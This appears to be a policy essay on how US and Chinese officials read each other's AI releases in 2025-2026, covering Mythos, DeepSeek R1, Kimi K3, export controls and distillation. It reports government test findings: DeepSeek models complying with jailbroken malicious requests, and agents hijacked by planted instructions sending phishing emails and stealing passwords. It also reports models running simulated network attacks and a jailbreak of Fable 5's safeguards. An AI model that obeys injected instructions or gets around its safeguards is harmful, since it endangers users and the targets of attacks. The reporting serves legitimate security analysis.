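On May 7, two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) announced the new version as a limited preview for people who defend computer systems.

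A Chinese security official looking at Project Glasswing would find both reassurance and cause for worry. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, Chinese users benefit too. The public announcement of Mythos is also reassuring, because a government planning a surprise attack would have preferred to keep the model secret. But Chinese software makers had no access to Mythos, so they couldn't use it to search their own products for flaws, while anyone with access could. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was an early tester, and in June it reportedly found several weaknesses in its own systems, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive Systems 'in Hours'* (2026). That use was defensive, but the NSA also breaks into foreign networks and could search those with the same model.

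Chinese commentators noticed how Anthropic was handling Mythos. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published in May in the newsletter Geopolitechs, said Anthropic seemed to be treating the model less like an internet product and more like a dangerous industrial system, or "even sensitive military technology". Its author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries. Anthropic had explained that most of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, which is a good reason for secrecy, but from outside it looks the same as secrecy for military reasons.

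State-owned media mostly accepted that the model was as powerful as Anthropic said. In June the financial news outlet Yicai reported a new warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told readers that they could no longer ignore Mythos's abilities and risks (*"自家模型也很危险"，Anthropic CEO再次"喊话"警惕AI风险* (2026), "'Our own model is dangerous too'"). In July the Shanghai television service Knews' *锚点｜AI没有暂停键，人类如何守住安全红线？* (2026) ("AI has no pause button") described the model as a disruptive breakthrough that had exceeded the industry's expectations. The alarm in both reports did not depend on assuming that Washington was hostile.

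Chinese security companies had a commercial reason to agree. NSFOCUS's *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), a proposal from one such company, bases its case for buying protection on Mythos's test results. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. These results are a reasonable cause for concern, though NSFOCUS, like Mulliner in 1909, stands to profit from that concern.

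By late June, Chinese security firms and state-run universities were building systems of autonomous AI agents and training specialists in both defence and attack, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). If the report is right about attack, an American company's attempt to help defenders contributed to a Chinese effort to improve offensive hacking. Some of that work was surely under way before April, though, and universities looking for funding may have relabelled old projects as responses to Mythos.

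In early July Chinese officials met Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, to discuss limiting access to their models, and considered using national security law against AI theft. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) connects this to the alarm over Mythos. But the American and Chinese governments were also arguing over distillation, which may have concerned Beijing at least as much.

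These are all public acts and statements. Reports of what officials say privately are fewer and harder to check. In *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, Stan (2026) reported in August that Chinese officials feared the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. Xi Jinping was then preparing to meet Donald Trump, while China was publicly promoting cheap and open AI to the rest of the world. The private fear goes further than the public statements because it concerns what Washington would do with the model as well as what the model can do. It may also be more honest, but officials sometimes share worries with foreign journalists to influence a negotiation, and the coming meeting made it a good time to complain about a model that China could not use.

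### Chen Yixin's article

Six weeks later a senior official, Chen Yixin, made part of this worry public in an article published on September 13 on the WeChat account of *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. In the text published by the news outlet Caixin, Chen opened by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between great powers. He then set out six risks and explained each in the Chinese text. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) lists them in his order.

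The first of Chen's six risks is political. He wrote that hostile forces were using fake video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, and that this threatened the political system itself. The second concerns Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which he saw as marking a new phase in which machines find software flaws on an industrial scale and AI fights AI. The third is espionage and leaks, including leaks by Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. The fourth is monopoly, the fifth is disruption to how the state governs society, and the last is the changing character of war. His example was the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he thought AI had gone from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

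The passage on hacking attracted most of the foreign attention, but Chen wrote little in it about American intentions and did not name the countries he thought had the new abilities. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a similar warning about what frontier models could do, as Martin noted.

Chen was more suspicious in the section on monopoly, where he accused certain countries of using their lead in theory, model design and computing power to hold others back "in the name of" national security. He listed four methods: blacklists of foreign companies, technology controls, domination of technical standards, and closed-source ecosystems. The first two are government policies, and governments have at least some role in the third. But American companies chose to keep their weights private long before the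 government took much interest, mainly because they earn money by selling access. By including closed models, Chen treated a business decision as part of a state's plan, which is the mistake Jervis described of seeing a rival as more centralised than it is.

Chen had some grounds for this by September, since the Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 had closed at least one model to Chinese users. But some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed, including Alibaba with Qwen3-Max, and he did not suggest that Beijing was behind those decisions.

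Almost any way of releasing an American model could raise one of the concerns on Chen's list. If Chinese users can reach the model, they may leak secrets to it. If only selected defenders can use it, that is a sign of new offensive capabilities, and if the weights stay private, it contributes to monopoly. Chen also warned that outsiders could take control of devices through popular open-source agents, such as one nicknamed "Lobster". These are different dangers, and a security minister's job is to list dangers, so the list doesn't prove that he sees hostility in everything. But an American company that changed its form of release to reassure him would probably draw a different complaint.

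Chen didn't mention China's own hacking, which Beijing denies and Western researchers have often documented. A few days before his article, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan province, had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Chinese hackers were therefore already benefiting from the American models he described as a threat to China. His article also had a domestic purpose. It argued for a stronger system of AI security, which would presumably bring his ministry influence and money. For foreign readers, Chen presented AI as an "international public good" that could help poorer countries catch up, which contrasts favourably with models that only selected American companies may use.

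### Doubts about American motives

Many Chinese readers doubt that American companies mean what they say about the dangers of AI. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports that political analysts in Beijing look to company accounts and opinion polls to explain what American executives and politicians do. They read the same papers, blogs and posts as Americans in the field, but look for evidence of a coordinated plan against China. According to Zhang, they often miss how sincere some Americans are and how much those Americans quarrel with each other. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei supports export controls because he thinks AI will bring enormous power and democracies must therefore lead in it. The acquaintance was baffled that the reasoning could be so simple.

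A September 23 editorial in Yicai noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower development and then both released new models on September 22 (Yicai's *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), or "Defining AI safety scientifically"). It compared the fear of losing control of AI to early fears of the steam engine and the car. It did not accuse the companies of lying, but a reader could easily conclude that they had given up little by issuing their warnings.

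Some Chinese experts see strategic motives in American AI releases that others see as commercial. According to Geopolitechs, some have argued in unofficial talks that Washington proposes negotiations and shared limits when the American lead in a technology is small, and uses pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming. Others ask why the United States doesn't regulate its own companies first if it is so worried about frontier AI. American participants answer that states such as California have AI laws, that existing consumer protection rules also apply, and that an accident in one country would quickly harm the other.

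Belief in this supposed pattern makes it harder for American diplomats to negotiate limits on AI. A Chinese strategist who believes in it will take an offer to discuss AI safety as evidence that the American lead is shrinking, and Amodei had said that China might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos. The strategist would then be less willing to accept limits, because waiting would improve China's position. The theory can be tested, since it predicts that a United States far ahead of everyone would not offer talks at all. But it does not allow for an American official who proposes talks out of fear.

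Chinese engineers used to be among the most sympathetic readers of American labs, since they know the people and the work. Zhang thinks this is changing. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that the best AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He said that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang called the comparison abhorrent but noted that Chinese readers overwhelmingly supported Liu, that prominent media covered him sympathetically, and that DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. Commenters dismissed Amodei's warnings of major risks as tired alarmism. Readers who post about such an article are rarely typical, so this is weak evidence about Chinese engineers in general. Liu himself, however,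 was worried because he believed Anthropic's claims about what its models could do.

The idea that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were only marketing became hard to sustain once the model completed an attack simulation that no earlier model had finished. The test could not show why Anthropic restricted access, though, and a company can be honest about a danger and still benefit from the reputation this brings. A Chinese official who concludes that the danger is real but the stated motive is false has more reason for alarm than one who dismisses the warnings as advertising.

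Chinese officials don't generally dismiss the danger. On September 14, the day after Chen's article, the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its nonbinding AI governance framework. According to Martin, it lists "loss of control" as a core risk, the same fear that Americans had raised in the unofficial talks and that commenters on Liu's post had mocked.

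## How American officials and analysts have read Chinese AI releases

AlphaGo left Chinese officers afraid of falling behind, and in January 2025 a Chinese model raised a similar fear among Americans. DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek charged about a tenth as much.

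### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Much of the shock came from reports that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million. The figure comes from the company's technical report on V3, the model that it trained further to make R1. As Charles Mok explains in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours in all, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

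2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

With 2,048 chips, that many hours take about 57 days, so the figure is the rent on DeepSeek's machines for that stretch of training. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report acknowledged. It also leaves out the extra training that turned V3 into R1 and the price of buying chips. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 older Nvidia A100s, which Mok values at close to $80 million. Unnamed experts told Reuters that the earlier stages of development could have cost more than $1 billion.

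Mok saw no substantive evidence that DeepSeek's cost figure was false, though he thought the company had chosen it to look as economical as possible. The mistake was to compare the cost of renting chips for eight weeks with American companies' total spending on chips and data centres.

On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 18%, erasing $589 billion in market value. Sellers were betting that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Others cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using something more efficiently often increases its total use. The shares rose about 9% the next day.

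Politicians were calmer than investors. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call for our industries" but also "very much a positive development", because it might let Americans get the same results for less money. The House of Representatives' chief administrative officer told congressional offices not to use DeepSeek for official work during a review. The precaution was sensible whatever Beijing intended, since DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China, according to its privacy policy.

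R1 also started an argument about the chip controls, which some people thought had been proven a failure. But DeepSeek had built the model with Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the October 2022 rules, and could no longer buy it after Washington tightened those rules a year later. DeepSeek had about a quarter of its American rivals' computing power and described that shortage as its main constraint. An official could therefore have read R1 as evidence that the controls came too late, rather than that they didn't work.

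American officials had better evidence about DeepSeek's R1 than they used. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the model within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. Meanwhile, people argued about DeepSeek's own numbers and Nvidia's share price.

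### What the government's testers found

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and in software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks. One American model did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less.

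In security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

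Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described an evaluation of DeepSeek as one of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

The numbers support some of this, since a company that builds an agent on an easily hijacked model takes a real risk. But GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so the comparison doesn't show that Americans were wrong to find R1 impressive in January. The poor security is also weak evidence of Beijing's aims, because a small company that spent its money on capability and neglected safeguards would get the same scores as one ordered to spread vulnerable software. Chinese law requires public AI services to reflect "socialist core values", so a model made for Chinese users would repeat party narratives whether or not anyone hoped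 to persuade foreigners.

Users abroad were not put off. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and the evaluation.

### Kimi K3

The next big surprise came on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios declared the next day that America's "commanding lead" was gone. But Moonshot had written in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3's overall performance still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the gap. Fortune (2026) reported a claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, but the launch post uses that word to describe one set of programming tasks.

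K3's scores depended a good deal on who chose the test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers comparing anonymous answers on the site Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the part of a program that users see. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 (2026) counted the results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published.

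| Test | Who ran it or published it | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, by developers' votes | Arena | First | All behind K3 |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 57, third place | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ahead |
| 35 benchmarks | Moonshot AI | Beats Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, Fable 5 on 12 | |
| Building working attacks on a web browser's engine | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% | 76% for the leading models |
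| Simulated 32-step network attack | UK AISI and CAISI | Reaches step 17 on average | Leading models reach step 28.5 |

K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 are also weaker than they look. Two came on Moonshot's in-house tests, and another was by a tenth of a point. In the government tests, the most capable American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 never did. But K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, badly defended company networks on its own. An official worried about hospitals therefore had reason to worry about K3, even though it was well behind the best American models.

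The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model's uneven scores could come from distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking. But a company that prioritized paying customers over hacking ability could produce the same pattern.

K3 was a smaller leap than the headlines implied. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Epoch AI has also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. Policymakers were surprised partly because they had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months.

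### How Washington reacted to K3

Prominent Americans took K3 as confirmation of what they already thought. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and dislikes AI regulation, said it showed "how you lose the AI race". The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, who has long criticised the industry's spending, asked what American companies had got for a trillion dollars and wanted Congress to investigate. This is Jervis's first misreading, though here it concerned America's failings more than China's aims. All three could be partly right, but K3 alone was not enough evidence to determine which of them was.

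Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China). But he was less certain in an interview for *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". The same article lists three questions now facing officials: how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese ones at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

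On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan's *White House* (2026)), and Moonshot denied the distillation. Investigators can check Kratsios's claim that the company broke rules. His account also made K3 less impressive, since a model that depended on American chips and models would be weaker evidence of what China could do alone.

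*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes how some people in Silicon Valley and Washington began to discuss banning Chinese open models. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary reposted by ChinaTechNews, objected that a ban would not stop hackers elsewhere from downloading the models. It noted that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had just used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in during a test.

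### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

American debates about these releases are often about why a company would give away a model that was so expensive to build. Some analysts think Beijing uses open weights to gain influence and set technical standards. Others think Chinese companies are trying to win users from stronger rivals, or that they have too few chips to serve those users themselves.

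The evidence for a state strategy includes Xi Jinping's speech at a Shanghai AI conference on July 17, the day after K3's launch, in which he urged his audience to take up a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China (2026). The next day the Beijing municipal government advertised K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). There is also a precedent in telecommunications. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official David Edelman compared cheap open models to China's approach to 5G mobile networks, where manufacturing and technical standards left Americans dependent on foreign hardware.

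But Chinese companies had been publishing model weights for years before Xi's speech, and the conference had a fixed date, so any company with a product to sell would have wanted to time a release to it. In the same speech, Xi warned about the pace of AI's advance. Earlier that month, Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba and ByteDance whether to limit access to their models, which they presumably would not have done so soon if the government had designed openness as a weapon.

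The commercial explanation fits Moonshot well. NDTV reported that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, rose from about $200 million in April to $300 million in June. After K3's success, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. K3 was also too expensive to be an attempt to flood the world with cheap AI. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of output, compared with $4 for its previous model. On Artificial Analysis's tests, an average task cost $0.94 with K3, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. K3 can be downloaded, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so most customers will pay someone else to run it.

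Publishing weights also helps an unfamiliar company overcome foreign customers' distrust. A bank that won't send its records to a server in Beijing might still run a Chinese model on its own machines. Edelman said American companies had told him privately that they were uncomfortable with Chinese open models but used them because they cost 5% as much as American ones.

CNN's *What is China's Kimi K3* (2026) reports that demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers in K3's first two days and the company stopped taking new subscribers. This is the best evidence for the chip shortage. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by letting others run its model, which also helps explain why Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, has kept Qwen3-Max closed.

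The reason DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave in July 2024 is harder to classify. He said that Nvidia owed its position to a community of Western companies and researchers, and that China needed a similar ecosystem. He wanted Chinese companies to stop following and start inventing. An American official could interpret this as national strategy, but ambitious founders in many countries say similar things without being told to.

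Chinese companies began to publish model weights for commercial reasons and because chips were scarce, and they could continue because the state approved. The releases give Beijing influence whether or not it planned them, so Americans can reasonably worry about that influence without concluding that each release is an act of government policy.

### When is a company an arm of the state?

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for treating Chinese models as a threat. Daniel Remler, who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, argues that the main risks come from China's political system. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every company to help the intelligence services. Regulators review public AI services before launch and can demand training data and model parameters.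 Remler accepts that practical obstacles slow the army's use of commercial AI, but writes that no Chinese company could refuse a request from the Communist Party.

Remler distinguishes the party's direct use of AI from the dependence that spreads as foreigners adopt Chinese models. He thinks this dependence gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Running a Chinese model on one's own computers keeps data out of China, but he points out that the model keeps its political slant and security flaws. He also wants Washington to judge Chinese models by what they can do, because rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. The reaction to K3 a month later supported his view. He recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese release, but the K3 assessment took seven days.

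Remler is convincing about what Beijing could make a company do, but his argument is weaker when he treats the releases themselves as evidence of control. He notes that a party so intolerant of rivals is eager to spread AI, and calls this "testimony to the robustness of this apparatus of control". If the party had kept its models at home, he could have cited that as control too. An official who would take either choice as evidence of control learns nothing from the one the party makes. Team B reasoned in a similar way about the missing Soviet submarine detectors.

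Chinese officers make similar arguments about American models. Remler reports that in 2023 Chinese military commentators warned that Western AI, trained on data full of Western political values, could subtly change how its users behaved. He also notes that the American military reportedly used Claude to help choose targets in Iran, where it struck more than 1,000 in the first day. A Chinese analyst could use those facts to write a version of *Red Lines* about Anthropic. That version would miss that American companies have far more room than Chinese ones to refuse military work, as Google did when it gave up its Pentagon drone contract in 2018.

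The assumption that a Chinese company acts for the state is best founded for Z.ai, which earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises and has close government ties. Washington put it on the Entity List in January 2025. DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, which had been buying Nvidia chips since 2021, and recruited new graduates who largely chose their own tasks. Mok thinks it unlikely that the state planned DeepSeek's rise, unlike Huawei's work on chips. Chinese soldiers, factories and police surveillance units quickly adopted R1, but so did Microsoft and Nvidia, which offered it to their own customers. Anyone can use an open-weight model, so military use is poor evidence that the developer is working with the military. Procurement records are better evidence because they show sales. In one set of Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024, 70% of the AI suppliers were newer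 vendors that reported no state ownership.

Moonshot falls somewhere in between. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and turned down a job at Apple. He said in 2024 that he returned to China partly because of "government and venture-capital support". State support makes a company easier to influence, but it doesn't show that officials choose what the company releases or when.

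Members of Congress have been less careful with the distinction. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees published a joint investigation, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The title presents many competing companies as a single actor with one plan and American buyers as victims, though the companies that spoke to Edelman had compared prices.

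### Is China racing toward AGI?

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, doubts that Beijing is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the United States. If it were, Americans could learn something about a dangerous national project from even an ordinary product launch. In June 2026 Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want to put it into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. American labs are far more interested in reaching AGI first. Edelman agreed about the labs and added that American officials often talk about a race to justify policies they already favour. But he thought the idea of a race was more deeply built into Chinese politics and economics than into America's.

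*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reached a similar conclusion. It relied mainly on an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university, who told a meeting in Tokyo that some big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI but that AGI drives neither party policy nor most investment. The testimony is useful, but it is one person's view, and a Chinese academic at an international meeting has reason to make the Chinese government sound moderate.

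Official plans mostly support Chan's view. The AI Plus initiative of 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy and government, and the current five-year plan makes that a priority. The same plan also lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion. Xi calls technology "the main arena of international competition", and the Politburo mentioned AGI in 2023. But none of these plans or statements sets a deadline for AGI or establishes a programme to reach it.

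The companies' goals are more ambitious than the plans. Liang says that AGI is DeepSeek's ultimate goal, and Remler finds the same vision at Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot describes its work as a "sustained push at the scaling frontier", and says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work tuning the low-level code that runs on its chips. That is a step toward AI that helps build its successors, which American labs also want. Chan's remark that AGI isn't the overriding goal of most Chinese founders may be true of the hundreds of smaller companies, but not of those whose releases alarm Washington.

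Chinese AI companies have far less to spend than their American rivals. Chan cited estimates that Americans would spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing equipment in 2027. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has more than ten times as much computing power as China if it exports no advanced chips there. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Edelman guessed that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon together had more spare cash than the Chinese Communist Party could direct to AI.

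Low spending is weaker evidence of modest aims than it looks, though, because a government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips would also spend less and turn to robots and factory software, where China is strong. How the government uses the chips it has is better evidence. A state racing for AGI would probably concentrate them in one or two laboratories and keep the results secret. Moonshot instead ran out of computing power two days after launching the strongest model in China, then published the weights, which allowed Americans to study them.

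The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are chasing AGI, while the government wants AI used everywhere but hasn't organised itself to get to AGI first. That could change, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a five-year plan. If Beijing told its best labs to stop publishing weights and gave most of the country's advanced chips to one of them, American officials would have much better grounds for alarm than K3 gave them.

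## Whether releases and government responses have formed a spiral since 2025

American officials spent the summer of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. In October, Beijing proposed export controls that could cover models as large as Kimi K3, though it has not told its AI companies to stop publishing weights. A month later, Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. This sequence looks like a spiral, in which each government's precautions frighten the other into taking more, but governments also act for reasons unrelated to a rival's latest move.

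If a government's move is part of a spiral, it should have come soon after a release or threat by the rival country, and officials should have cited that release or the rival's aims. They also probably wouldn't have acted without the release or threat. The table lists the main moves and the reasons officials gave for them.

| Date | Official move | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Washington announces the end of a Biden-era rule on exports of AI chips to most of the world | The rule "would have stifled American innovation" |
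| June 12, 2026 | Washington requires a licence before foreigners can use two Anthropic models | Military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get them |
| July 2026 | American officials threaten Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions | Theft of American technology through distillation |
| July 27 | Beijing threatens countermeasures | "AI hegemony" and accusations without evidence |
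| September 8 | Three American security agencies issue a warning about distillation | It helps China's military and its hackers |
| September 9 | Beijing promises countermeasures if Washington acts on the warning | Distillation is a normal, neutral technique |
| October 16 | Beijing proposes export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI | National security, preventing misuse, keeping AI under human control |
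| November 16 | Washington requires licences for advanced chips sent to companies in five countries | The chips might reach China |
| November 17 | Beijing threatens countermeasures | Washington is abusing export controls |

The 2025 record gives the spiral account little support. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek published R1. His adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Trump is very unlikely to have been reacting to a model released that same day, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made. Four months later the Commerce Department dropped a chip export rule. The rule covered much of the world, so dropping it is only weak evidence about China policy, but it is not an obvious response to fear of R1.

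### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

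Lutnick did cite a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) noted that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The threat from Chinese military intelligence cannot have grown much in the three days after that.

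The situation changed when an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* identified the source as Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, would not confirm this to Congress and insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

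Others suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and which the administration had put on a national security blacklist. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials "were that seriously spooked by the model". In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of his finding about military intelligence. On June 26 he let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), and Anthropic restored both models the next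 day.

The order therefore followed an American release, and its most likely causes were a reported security flaw and a domestic quarrel. It doesn't fit a spiral, but it could still help to start one. The precedent matters more than the direct effect on Chinese users, which was small because Anthropic already refused to sell them Claude. In three published opinions since 2009, the department had held that using software remotely is not an export, but Lutnick treated it as one in his letter. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington was now willing to cut off any foreigner from any American model. The government didn't publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out, so people in Beijing, like everyone else, had to guess at its reasons.

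### The distillation dispute

Companies everywhere distil models, training a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a "teacher", which is often one of their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies that allegedly distil American models whose owners forbid it. The most valuable thing to copy is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model takes to work through a problem, because it is so expensive to develop.

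OpenAI and Anthropic made this accusation in February 2026, and the White House repeated it on April 23, twelve weeks before Kimi K3 came out. After the launch, the accusations became more specific and threatening. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on July 21 that the government had found traces of American watermarks in many Chinese models, and Kratsios accused Moonshot the next day. Senior officials also said Chinese companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

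The Chinese commerce ministry answered on July 27 that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reported the ministry's argument that Chinese models came out at about the same time as leading American ones. This is a weak defence, because a company can copy a rival's earlier model while building its own. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That may well be true, but companies that publish their weights generally expect others to build on them.

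On September 8 the FBI, the NSA and the American cyber defence agency, CISA, said in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had been distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (ABC News (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The agencies said the developers reached the models through several unauthorised routes and shared subscriptions bought in bulk. The state newspaper Global Times complained that the agencies had offered no evidence (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

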